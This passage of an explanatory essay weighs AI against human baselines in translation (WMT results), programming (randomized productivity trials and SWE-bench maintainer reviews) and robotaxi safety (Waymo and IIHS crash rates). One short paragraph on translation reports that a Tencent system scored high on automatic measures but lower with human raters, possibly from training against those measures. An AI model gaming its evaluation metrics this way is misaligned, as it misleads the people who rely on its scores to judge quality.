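| Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 | −3.4 |
| Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 | 4.2 |
| Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 | 6.3 |
| Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 | 12.9 |
| Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 | 0.2 |

The fall from 7 in 11 to 6 in 15 is only a rough measure of the trend, because the two years used different languages and texts. The organizers also made the 2025 test harder by using a program to pick news, speech and social media documents that were likely to be difficult for machines to translate. That should have favored the human translators, but the machines still won most of the contests.

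The significance of those wins depends on how good the human translations were. Different sponsors paid different agencies for each language. Kocmi and colleagues warn that the agencies' work may contain errors and may not be checked as carefully as a published novel or a sworn legal translation. The Russian translation looks weak. Raters placed it tenth, and two AI judges gave it the lowest average of the 13 human translations they scored. Gemini's 12.9-point lead in Russian is therefore good evidence that it beat this agency's translation, but much weaker evidence that it beats good Russian translators. In 2023, the organizers suspected that their Hebrew "human" translations were machine translations that had been corrected.

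The raters are another source of doubt. When all the raters for a language scored the same passages, the correlation between two raters averaged 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic but only 0.23 for Chinese and 0.28 for Japanese. A researcher with translation experience re-marked 40 of the English-to-Serbian documents and found that the official raters had overlooked nonexistent words and marked correct passages as wrong. Gemini still clearly beat the human translation. But the researcher also highlighted exceptionally idiomatic passages, which the official scoring does not take into account. These made up 4.2% of the words in the human translation and about 3.5% in Gemini's. A mid-table system called GemTrans had the most, 5.7%, but also made many grammatical errors.

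Re-rating translations can change their scores by more than most of the leads in the table. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) re-rated part of the 2024 material. GPT-4's translations had averaged 85.67 in the official ratings, but they averaged 69.99 in a new round under the same protocol and 76.47 under a more detailed one. The order of the systems also changed with the method. The systems now beat the human translation on accuracy, where Microsoft's critics had found machine translation lacking.

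### Literary texts and less-resourced languages

Literary texts produced the highest scores of 2025, although many people expect literature to be the last field where human translators are needed. The best system for each language except Maasai scored between 87 and 99 on them. However, the English literary text was two chapters of one amateur story from a fan-fiction site, and the organizers had not selected it for difficulty. Kocmi and colleagues add that raters who look for errors may give high marks to a translation that is correct but loses the author's voice. The result supports the claim that machines make few mistakes in simple fiction, but it is little evidence of whether readers would enjoy the translations.

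In Maasai, spoken in Kenya and Tanzania, Gemini scored 9.8 out of 100, significantly ahead of the human translation. Under WMT's rules, Gemini did better than a human, yet Kocmi and colleagues call the translations largely unusable. Many systems wrote Swahili instead. The four Maasai raters also barely agreed with each other, and the human translation's score of less than 10 suggests a problem with the translation, the rating or both.

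Results vary among the other less-resourced languages. In Icelandic, human translators beat every machine by about ten points, while in Bhojpuri, a language of northern India and Nepal, Gemini scored 94.9 against 92.6 for the human translation. Some systems that did well elsewhere scored very low in Egyptian Arabic because they wrote formal standard Arabic. Algharb, for example, came first in Chinese with 88.4 but scored 3.2 in Egyptian Arabic.

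Developers report rapid progress since then. Tencent's *Hy-MT3* (2026) describes a model that covers 102 languages, up from 38 in the previous version. An AI judge gave it an average score of 92.74 on 64 less-resourced languages paired with English, up from 67.75. AI judges can be wrong in ways that developers learn to exploit. Tencent's 2025 entry at WMT, Shy-hunyuan-MT, ranked first on automatic measures in almost every language, but human raters placed it lower, possibly because Tencent had used similar measures as the reward in training. Google had noticed a mild form of this in 2016, when extra training raised its system's automatic score from 40.35 to 41.16 but barely changed the human rating, which went from 4.46 to 4.44.

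Human raters are a difficult standard to return to, because good translations are now so similar that a typical annotator can hardly rank them. Tencent had ten professional annotators score the same 651 translations between Chinese and English. Their scores for a single translation had an average standard deviation of 15.6 points. When they compared two translations of the same text, they agreed with an expert panel's preference only 54.7% of the time on average, little better than chance. The AI judge agreed with the panel 59.9% of the time.

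### The human baseline in 2026

Cohere, an AI company that builds translation models, considers an expanded version of the 2024 WMT test mostly "solved" by the best systems. Its *North Small Translate* (2026) describes the 2026 test as significantly harder. But the annual count of human wins cannot continue as before, because the human baseline has changed. According to WMT (2026), the organizers encouraged translators to start from machine drafts, and many language pairs have no human translation.

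Some of the 2026 material includes human translations made from scratch. In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) used an AI judge to score these alongside corrected machine drafts. The corrected drafts ranked best, and the translations from scratch ranked in the middle, among the machine systems. The ranking alone can't distinguish between two explanations. The corrected drafts may have ranked higher because they had two rounds of work and the translations from scratch had only one. Or the judge may give higher scores to translations that stay close to the source sentence, as machine drafts do, and lower scores to those that restructure it.

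Where human translations are missing, researchers can build substitutes from machine output. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) found that such substitutes ranked 30 systems about as well as human translations did. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had written 23% of the substitutes, scored highest when systems were graded on similarity to them, but human raters placed it eighth.

### Time saved by correcting machine drafts

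Most customers need a usable text rather than a blind comparison of machines with translators, and a machine draft costs almost nothing. Kocmi and colleagues paid $250.80 for Gemini's translations of the main 2025 test and $31.70 for GPT-4.1's. The test contains a little over a million words, counting each text once per target language. At ten cents a word, human translators would have charged more than $100,000.

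Finding the mistakes in a machine translation is the expensive part of correcting it. Tencent checked 5,000 real-world translations by its previous model and found that 56% had at least one accuracy problem and 21.2% had something missing or added. Its new model cut the share with omissions or additions by 74%, to between 5% and 6%, and the share with mistranslations by 43%. Even at the lower rate, a customer who cannot tolerate an omission still has to pay someone to compare every translation with its source.

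Translators call correcting machine drafts post-editing. In 2018, Toral, Wieling and Way measured its effect on the speed of six professional literary translators working on a chapter of a fantasy novel in Catalan. The translators worked 36% faster when correcting drafts from a neural system than when translating from scratch, and 18% faster when correcting phrase-based drafts. At those speeds, a publisher adopting the neural system would save about 26% of its translators' time if they had been translating from scratch, but only 13% if they had been correcting phrase-based drafts. Today's drafts are much better, so the savings may be larger, but six people and one chapter are weak evidence for any general figure.

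Translators can work faster with software and still earn less per hour. A translator who works 36% faster finishes a ten-hour job in about 7 hours 20 minutes. If the client pays 60% of the full rate for post-editing, as in the invented example of the $100 translation, the client saves 40% but the translator's hourly income falls by 18%. To earn as much per hour as before, the translator would need 74% of the full rate.

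### How machines replace work without matching the best translators

Evidence on employment suggests losses, though it mostly predates current systems. Frey and Llanos-Paredes, economists at Oxford, compared US local labor markets in a 2025 study and found that translator employment had grown more slowly where people used Google Translate more. They estimated that the country would otherwise have added about 28,000 more translator jobs between 2010 and 2023. For most of that period, machine translation was clearly worse than professional translation. In a 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British trade union, 36% of responding translators said they had already lost work to generative AI, and 43% said it had reduced their income. Translators who had lost work may have been more likely to respond.

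The lowest prices for translation have fallen to levels no human translator could match. In 2025 a British company, GlobeScribe.ai, offered to translate works of fiction by AI for $100 each. *More on AI Translation* (languagehat, 2025) quotes the translator Victoria Livingstone, who suspects that such books will lose style and nuance. Livingstone tried ChatGPT on two phrases from an old job. It correctly translated a health insurer's phrase, "HIP's asthma program", which Google Translate had once rendered as asthma of the hip. But it translated an advertisement's "rubber duckies" literally into Spanish, although a Mexican colleague had found the literal phrase bizarre because the toy does not have the same cultural meaning in Mexico.

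An advertiser may gladly pay a person to catch the ducks, but most paid translation is less demanding. A client who orders a manual or a product listing is buying an adequate text from whoever is available at the price. For that client, the right human baseline is an ordinary agency job, and WMT's human translations are closer to that than to prize-winning literary work. For a little-known author with $100, as for the charity in the invented example, the alternative may be no translation at all.

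Suppose a company pays for 1,000 hours of translation a year. It starts sending out a quarter of the work, such as internal notes, as unchecked machine output. For another 60%, translators correct machine drafts at the speed measured in the Catalan experiment. They still translate the last 15%, mostly advertising and contracts, from scratch. The company now needs about 590 hours, 41% fewer, even though the machine has not matched a translator on any of the work that people still do.

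Cheaper translation could also lead the company to translate more. Translators' hours would return to 1,000 if the company translated about 70% more text in the same proportions. If most of the extra text is the kind nobody checks, the company could translate several times as much as before and still employ fewer translators.

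## Trials of programmers working with and without AI

Most programmers who use AI work alongside it, so one way to judge the AI is to compare their work with and without it. This is hard to do fairly when programmers choose their own tools, because those who adopt AI early may already be faster and may use it only for tasks that suit it.

A randomized trial avoids this by randomly assigning which programmers get AI, or which tasks they may use it on. If a coin flip decides whether AI is allowed on each of 200 tasks, the hard tasks are equally likely to end up in either group, and researchers can calculate how large an imbalance might arise by chance. The time spent on the tasks done without AI is then the counterfactual baseline, a rough estimate of how long the other tasks would have taken without it.

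Researchers can randomly assign AI access by person or by task. Programmers differ greatly in speed, so a trial that randomizes people needs many participants. A trial that randomizes tasks can compare each programmer's work with and without AI, but programmers may influence the result by choosing which tasks to include.

### Early trials of GitHub Copilot

For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues hired 95 freelance programmers in May and June 2022 to write a simple web server in JavaScript. They randomly assigned 45 of the programmers to use GitHub Copilot, which suggests lines and whole functions as a programmer types. The other 50 could use anything else, including web search. All the programmers could see the 12 automatic tests their program had to pass, and faster programmers earned more, from $20 to $160.

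Programmers with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and those without it took 161. That is 55.8% less time, with a 95% confidence interval from 21% to 89%. The paper calls this "55.8% faster", but finishing in 71 minutes instead of 161 means working about 2.3 times as fast. The averages leave out the 25 programmers who did not finish.

Writing a small program from scratch is a favorable test for an AI, because the AI's training data probably contained many similar programs. The trial did not assess code quality beyond the 12 tests. Three of the four authors worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which sells Copilot.

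Cui, Demirer and colleagues, in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, studied programmers doing their ordinary jobs. Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer each gave a random subset of their developers access to Copilot before the rest. According to MIT Sloan, the companies designed and ran the experiments, and the researchers analyzed the data. Across the 4,867 developers, those with Copilot completed 26% more tasks, measured by pull requests. The standard error was 10.3 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 46%.

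If the developers worked the same hours, completing 26% more tasks means they spent about 21% less time on each, well short of the 56% reduction in the web server trial. The gain may also have varied between companies. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) cites another paper by Cui's team, which reported that weekly pull requests rose by 13% to 22% at Microsoft and 7.5% to 8.7% at Accenture.

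The number of pull requests is a convenient metric because companies record it automatically, but programmers decide how large to make each one. A programmer who starts splitting a week's work into two pull requests instead of one doubles the count without doing more work.

### METR's trial of experienced programmers

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR fixed the tasks in their trial in advance so that longer code or smaller pull requests could not make AI look better. They recruited 16 programmers who had contributed to large open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed real bugs and features they meant to work on, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each one.

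The programmers completed 246 tasks between February and June 2025, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. The average task took two hours, and METR paid them $150 an hour. Most programmers used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models available at the time.

Programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer. The slowdown was unexpected, even to the programmers, who still believed after the trial that AI had made them faster.

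| Estimate | Change in time with AI | A task that takes 100 minutes without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 61 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 62 minutes |
| Programmers' forecast | −24% | 76 minutes |
| Programmers' belief afterward | −20% | 80 minutes |
| Measured effect | +19% | 119 minutes |

The programmers could have ignored the AI and worked at their usual speed. They used it on most of the tasks where they could, presumably because they thought it was helping. Screen recordings show that they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to the code they did accept.

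Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five: overconfidence in AI, unreliable AI output, the size of the projects, unwritten project knowledge that the AI lacked, and the programmers' familiarity with the code. The slowdown was greater on the kinds of tasks the programmers knew best. The projects averaged over a million lines of code, and someone who has worked on one for five years often knows right away where a bug is. The researchers caution that 246 tasks are too few to say much about any single explanation. They also expect AI could substantially speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

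Measuring output in lines of code would have reversed the trial's verdict. When AI was allowed, programmers wrote 47% more lines for each hour they had expected a task to take.

### What programmers believe about their own speed

The 39-point gap between belief and measurement is a reason to distrust anyone's report of how much AI speeds them up, though people don't always exaggerate. Peng's freelancers guessed that Copilot raised their productivity by 35%, when it had more than doubled their speed. Becker's programmers were good at predicting which tasks would take longest, but not how AI would change those times.

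Self-reported speedups have since become much larger. METR (2026) surveyed 349 engineers, researchers and other technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent said AI made their work three times as fast. If they exaggerated by the same factor as the programmers in the 2025 trial, their work would really be about twice as fast, but the factor may have changed because the tools and the people have.

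The survey also asked how much more valuable AI made people's work, and the median answers were lower, from 1.4 to 2 times depending on the wording. A researcher might use AI to build a data display in an hour instead of a day, but the display may be worth little, and without AI the researcher would have skipped it.

METR gives reasons to doubt even the lower figures. Its own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions, and METR, which could examine public work by two of them, judged that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented.

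### When programmers refuse to work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that tasks took the returning programmers 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Tasks took the new recruits 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. These are METR's latest estimates against a baseline of no AI, and both intervals include zero.

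METR nevertheless thinks the programmers probably did work faster with AI, because the trial was missing many of the people and tasks that AI helps most. More programmers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

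A trial's result can depend heavily on which tasks programmers submit. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks, and AI shortens eight of them from 100 minutes to 95 each and the other two from 20 hours to 2 each. If the programmer submits all ten, the researchers should find that AI cuts the total time by 69%. If the programmer holds back the two long ones, they should find a cut of 5%. A fair coin flip doesn't prevent this, because it only applies to the tasks that are submitted.

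Some programmers also left tasks unfinished when they were randomly assigned to work without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people abandon the slowest tasks, those that remain make working without AI look quicker than it is. Refusals, withheld tasks and abandoned tasks therefore all make the estimated speedup too small. METR says the selection affected a minority of programmers and tasks, which limits the bias, but it expects the problem to grow as AI improves. It had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

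Other problems could bias the result either way. Some programmers worked on something else while an AI agent was running, so they found it hard to say how long the task had taken. Some produced different documentation or tests when they had AI.

Even with better recruitment, the time AI saves on the withheld tasks would depend on what the programmer would have done without it. If they would have done the 20-hour job by hand, AI saves 18 hours. If they would have left it undone, AI saves no time, and they have spent two more hours on a result that may or may not be worth it.

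METR has since used an older AI model as the baseline instead of no AI. Its *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to work with Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. They had eight hours to make a program that trains an AI model run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup.

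Participants in the pilot did not have to give up AI and could not hold back tasks, so the design avoids the main faults of the previous trial. But it compares a new system with an earlier one, so it does not show how either compares with working unaided. It also covers only one task, which has an unusually clear measure of success.

### More code and less finished software

Companies have far more data than any trial, but they usually don't choose at random who uses AI. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) studied tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers during the company's early 2026 rollout of Claude Code and a similar version of Copilot, which can both carry out a series of steps by themselves. Engineers who adopted these agents merged about 24% more pull requests than the researchers estimate they would have otherwise, and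 the gain lasted throughout the four-month study.

Copilot had been in Microsoft engineers' code editors for years, so the 24% is what agents added to a workplace that already used AI. The total gain over working without AI could be larger.

Writing code is an early step in making software, and gains tend to shrink in the later steps. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compared companies that adopted AI at different times, using records from 718 firms up to March 2026. After firms adopted agents, their programmers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests. A resolved issue means that the code was in use, and the number of resolved issues did not rise significantly. The data rule out an increase of more than 12%.

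The bottleneck was code review. An agent can write a change in minutes, but a colleague still has to understand and check it before it goes into the product. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, drew more comments and led to revisions more often. A French news report, *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*, reports a 49% increase in review time.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a similar pattern with larger gains. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reports that AI tools raised developers' coding activity by up to 180%, the number of projects by 50% and the number of releases by 30%. More apps reached popular app stores, but downloads and user reviews did not rise to match.

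Some drawbacks of using AI appear only later. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) followed open-source projects that adopted Cursor. They added 28.6% more lines of code on average, but the only significant gain in speed came in the first two months. Warnings from automatic code checkers rose by 30.3% and code complexity by 41.6%, and both increases persisted. In a randomized trial with 52 developers, Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) found that those who used AI understood the code less well afterward, except when they used it for explanations.

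Researchers have not agreed on which of these outcomes should count as productivity. In their literature review, *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) counted 187 measures of productivity or related concepts, of which a single study typically uses five.

### What SWE-bench counts as a solved problem

Benchmarks test what a model can do without a programmer's help. SWE-bench, on which Cognition reported Devin's score, uses problems that people have already fixed in open-source projects. According to Epoch AI, the model receives the code from before the fix and a description of the problem, and writes a patch, a set of changes to the code. A program applies the patch and runs two sets of tests.

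Suppose a spreadsheet program crashes when someone opens an empty file. The first set of tests opens empty files, and these tests fail on the old code but should pass once the bug is fixed. The second set checks that the patch has not broken things that already worked, such as opening ordinary files. If every test passes, the benchmark counts the problem as solved.

The most widely cited version, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 problems that people screened for fairness. Epoch AI estimates that 5% to 10% of them are still flawed. OpenAI points out that programmers write tests for their own fix, so the tests can reject a different one that works equally well. The best models solved 40% to 52% of the problems in early 2025, when Becker's programmers were working more slowly with AI than without it. Models have since saturated the benchmark.

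### What project maintainers would accept

Maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, may reject a patch that passes the tests, because they also care whether the code is readable and follows the project's conventions. METR (2026) had four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects review 296 patches by five AI models without telling them who or what had written each one. The maintainers knew that the patches had passed the automatic tests.

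METR also gave the maintainers 47 patches that people had written and the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. Some of the rejections probably reflect disagreements between reviewers about style. Without the human patches, METR would have blamed the AI for every rejection, including those a good programmer would also have received.

The maintainers accepted between a third and a half of the AI patches that passed the tests. They accepted 68% of the human patches, and after dividing the AI rates by that figure, METR concludes that about half of the passing AI patches fell short of the maintainers' standard. The models' scores from maintainers averaged 24 percentage points below their benchmark scores with this adjustment and 35 points below without it.

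Some of the rejected patches did not fix the problem or broke something else. Others worked but were badly written, which became a more common reason for rejection as models improved. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, many more patches passed the tests, but the share that maintainers would accept hardly changed. Benchmark scores may have risen faster than acceptance by maintainers, but METR calls the evidence for this weak. The difference shrinks when METR looks only at models that were the best available when they were released.

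Each model had a single attempt, which put the AI at a disadvantage, since a human programmer usually gets comments from a reviewer and tries again. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems with style. But the maintainers also made the task easier than ordinary work by ignoring the usual requirement to write new tests. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so the results are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

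AI patches do better when a person is involved. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) examined 567 real pull requests that programmers had made with Claude Code and found that projects merged 83.8% of them. The programmers chose the AI's tasks, could correct its work and decided what to submit, so this figure describes people working with AI, unlike METR's, which describes AI working alone.

The maintainers' standard for accepting patches may also be changing. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) compared 669 developers in projects that adopted agents with 228 in projects that did not. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive in both groups. If this continues, maintainers could accept more AI patches in a few years even if the patches are no better.

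On SWE-bench, "solved" means that a patch passed the tests. In METR's review, it means that someone would take responsibility for the patch, and in Chen and Stratton's data, it means that customers were using it. A model could score near the maximum on SWE-bench while its patches still needed a lot of human work to meet the other two standards.

### Why the trials disagree

The randomized trials differ in their tasks, programmers, tools and outcomes, often all at once.

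| Trial | Tools | Programmers and work | Effect of AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Copilot, 2022 | 95 freelancers, one small new program | 56% less time | 21% to 89% less |
| Cui and colleagues | Copilot | 4,867 employees, ordinary work | 26% more pull requests | 6% to 46% more |
| Becker and colleagues | Early 2025 | 16 programmers, projects they knew well | 19% more time | 2% to 39% more |
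| METR, returning programmers | Late 2025 | 10 programmers, their own projects | 18% less time | 38% less to 9% more |
| METR, new programmers | Late 2025 | 47 programmers, more varied projects | 4% less time | 15% less to 9% more |

The newest tools did not produce the largest gain, most likely because the tasks differed. Peng's freelancers used Copilot in 2022, which was far weaker than the Claude that Becker's programmers used in 2025, but they had to write a short, standard program with no existing code to understand. Becker's programmers had to fit each change into a million lines of code and satisfy a demanding reviewer.

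Experience matters too, though years of programming may matter less than knowledge of the project. Peng's freelancers had been coding for six years on average, but they were new to the task. In both Copilot studies, less experienced programmers gained more, although in Peng's the difference could be due to chance.

The effect of newer tools is easiest to see in the ten programmers who took part in both METR trials. In the first trial, a task that would take 100 minutes without AI took 119 minutes with it, on average across all 16 programmers. In the second, it took the returning ten 82 minutes. Better AI probably explains much of this change, but the programmers had also had more practice with AI, and the tasks they submitted had changed. The confidence intervals for the two results overlap between 2% and 9% more time with AI, so chance cannot be ruled out.

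Differences in what the trials measured explain much of the remaining disagreement, but not all of it. Cui's team counted pull requests and Becker's timed tasks fixed in advance, so Cui's 26% and Becker's 19% are not opposite results on the same measure. But according to Murphy-Hill and colleagues, even randomized field trials that count merged pull requests disagree, with some finding no significant change and others a significant rise.

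### AI programming in late 2026 by each baseline

AI programming has advanced more slowly than vendors claimed it would, but it is catching up. AI writes most of the new code at Anthropic, though this happened later than the company's chief executive forecast. Claims about how much AI speeds up programmers are harder to judge, because METR's trials comparing work with and without AI used tools from 2025.

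Progress over prior systems is large and well supported. Models used to solve about half of SWE-bench Verified and now saturate it. On METR's time horizon measure, the length of the tasks they can finish has grown from hours to about a working week. In METR's pilot, people with Fable 5 worked 1.8 times as fast as people with Opus 4.6.

When models are compared with humans, the verdict depends on who checks the work. Models now pass automatic tests on most problems that programmers once had to fix. In 2025, maintainers would have rejected about half of the passing patches, and nobody has published a similar review of the latest models. Hong found in November 2026 that, on a broader range of office tasks, no model met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

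Companies that adopt AI get more code and a smaller increase, if any, in finished software. Individual programmers appear to value it highly. The median respondent to METR's survey said they would give up 29% of their salary for a month to keep their AI tools, and some programmers turned down $50 an hour because they would have had to do half of the work without AI. Some of the programmers in the 2025 trial said that working with AI took less effort, which could make it worth having even when it saves no time.

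## Waymo's crash record compared with human drivers

Researchers have to study robotaxi safety by observing the cars in service, because passengers aren't randomly assigned to a robotaxi or a human driver the way programmers can be assigned to work with or without AI. Waymo, which shares a parent company with Google, publishes the most data. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271 million miles with nobody at the wheel.

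Unlike a test, observing a system in use captures real injuries on real streets, and over enough miles even rare failures turn up. But no one can observe how people would have driven the same trips. Researchers estimate this counterfactual baseline from the crashes of ordinary drivers in the same cities, who may use different roads at different times and often don't report their crashes.

### Which crashes, miles and drivers to count

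A crash rate, the number of crashes per mile driven, depends heavily on which crashes count. Since 2021 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has required companies to report crashes involving their automated cars. Until June 2025 this covered any physical contact. Human drivers generally have to report a crash to the police only if someone is injured or the damage exceeds a threshold, typically $1,000, and many don't report even those crashes, to protect their insurance rates. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (2023), by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo, cites an estimate that people fail to report 60% of property-damage crashes and 32% of injury crashes. One remedy is to count only police-reportable crashes, those serious enough that a person would ordinarily report them.

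Crash rates per mile can count either crashes or crashed cars. When two cars collide, the police record one crash but two crashed cars. In 2022, according to Waymo, Americans had 1.9 crashes per million miles, but 3.3 cars crashed per million miles. A robotaxi company counts each of its own cars that crashes, so its rate should be compared with 3.3. Comparing it with 1.9 would make a fleet of exactly average safety look over 70% more dangerous than average.

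The result also depends on which drivers and roads are included in the human baseline. San Francisco's drivers have about 40% more police-reported crashes per mile than the national average, so the same robotaxi looks better compared with them than with American drivers in general. Because Waymo's cars have driven mostly on city streets, researchers usually exclude freeway crashes and miles from the human figures.

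### The IIHS study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, published its own comparison in July 2026. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, started with 1,692 federal reports from 2021 to 2024 about automated cars from Waymo, Cruise, Zoox and other companies. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They excluded about a quarter of these, leaving 736, because the car was not on a public road, a person was driving, or the event was not really a crash, such as a parking gate coming down on a car.

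The three researchers then read the company's description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They disregarded robotaxi-specific costs, such as broken sensors, and the reputational pressure on a company. A crash always counted if an airbag went off, but probably didn't if someone complained of pain but left the scene. Two of the three had to agree on an answer, and all three discussed the remaining cases. They answered yes for 80 incidents, maybe for 79 and no for 577, and counted every maybe as a yes to be cautious.

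Of the resulting 159 police-reportable crashes, 64 involved Waymo cars without a driver. Those cars had covered just under 50 million miles, a rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had about 900,000 police-reported crashes in 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval: 60% to 75%). Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, based on 14 crashes.

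Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, mocked how much sorting this took, but the sorting does matter. The study lists 372 reported contacts involving driverless Waymos, including minor ones. The table's middle row is the study's result, and the other two rows are calculated from its counts.

| Driverless Waymo crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with the human rate of 4.06 |
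|---|---|---|---|
| Every reported contact | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
| Police-reportable, "yes" or "maybe" | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| Police-reportable, "yes" only | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

The top row compares every scrape by a Waymo, however slight, with only those human crashes reported to the police, so it would be unfair to conclude that Waymo's cars crash nearly twice as often as people. In Waymo's data to June 2026, 41% of the collisions with vehicles or objects changed neither vehicle's speed by as much as 1 mph.

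Teoh and colleagues found 64 police-reportable Waymo crashes. Waymo would match the human rate only with about 203, more than three times as many, so the researchers would have had to misjudge a great many incidents to be wrong about which rate was lower. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) used a language model to apply a similar rule to the federal descriptions and classified 26.8% of the incidents as police-reportable, compared with 21.6% for Teoh and colleagues. If Waymo's count rose in the same proportion, to about 79, its rate would still be 61% below the human one.

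Both studies rely on descriptions written by the companies, which is a weakness. Jang found 512 incidents in which a company had named a police agency elsewhere in its report. For 237 of them, the description left out the police and the model rated the crash as not reportable. In a similar check by Teoh and colleagues, the federal data noted police involvement in 68% of the crashes they had marked yes, 42% of the maybes and 16% of the noes. Those percentages imply about 180 incidents with police involvement, about 13% more than the 159 they counted, although they took the percentages as a sign that their count was, if anything, too high. Raising Waymo's total by 13% would still leave its rate 64% lower than the human rate, so the discrepancy weakens their claim to have been cautious more than it weakens the result.

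### San Francisco and Austin

Waymo's advantage varied widely between cities.

| City | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |

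The overall human crash rate gives little weight to San Francisco, where Waymo did about a third of its driving, but correcting for this barely changes the comparison. At each city's human crash rate, people driving the same miles as Waymo would have had about 192 crashes. Waymo had 64, or 67% fewer.

The headline of Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singles out Austin, where Waymo's crash rate was 3% higher than the human rate. That result rests on two crashes in 555,000 miles, which are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles. With one crash fewer, Waymo's rate would have been 48% lower than the human rate. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in the city, and it reports 84% fewer injury crashes there than it estimates for human drivers.

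San Francisco's 35% is based on more crashes, but the human figure is doubtful. Injury crashes make up 53% of the human total there but only 29% in Phoenix, which suggests that many minor crashes around San Francisco are missing from police records. Kusano and colleagues had noticed the same pattern across California. For injury crashes alone, Waymo's rate was below the human rate by similar amounts in the three larger cities: 76% in San Francisco, 77% in Los Angeles and 81% in Phoenix, although these figures are based on only five, two and seven crashes respectively.

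The San Francisco result also depends on the area the baseline covers. Waymo drove mostly within the city, while the IIHS baseline includes Oakland and other surrounding areas. For the city alone, Kusano and colleagues used a 2022 human rate of 5.86 police-reported crashes per million miles. The rate of 1.56 that IIHS found for Waymo would be 73% lower than that, compared with 35% lower than the IIHS baseline.

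### Waymo's own figures

Waymo regularly updates a public comparison of its crash record with that of human drivers. Over the 271.3 million miles to June 2026, it reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had, and 82% fewer crashes with any injury. By its figures, that is about 3 serious crashes instead of 58, and about 183 injury crashes instead of 1,024.

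The 82% is almost the same as the 81% that IIHS found, but the underlying crash rates are very different. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for its own cars, more than twice the 0.28 in the IIHS study, partly because it includes injuries too slight for anyone to report to the police. Its rate for human drivers is 3.77, or 2.5 times the IIHS figure. Waymo raises the police figures to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report, and it gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Without the allowance for unreported crashes, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

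The human baseline also changes between updates. Waymo lowered its estimate of the human rate in San Francisco from 7.91 injury crashes per million miles in an earlier edition to 6.71 now. Its own rate in the city fell from 0.88 to 0.67 over the same period, so it stayed close to 90% below the human rate.

Waymo bases its slogan on a favorable metric. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) quotes the company as calling its robotaxis "more than 10 times safer than the average human driver", which is true of serious-injury crashes. The human rate is 5.6 times Waymo's for crashes with any injury, and 3.2 times Waymo's for police-reportable crashes in the IIHS study.

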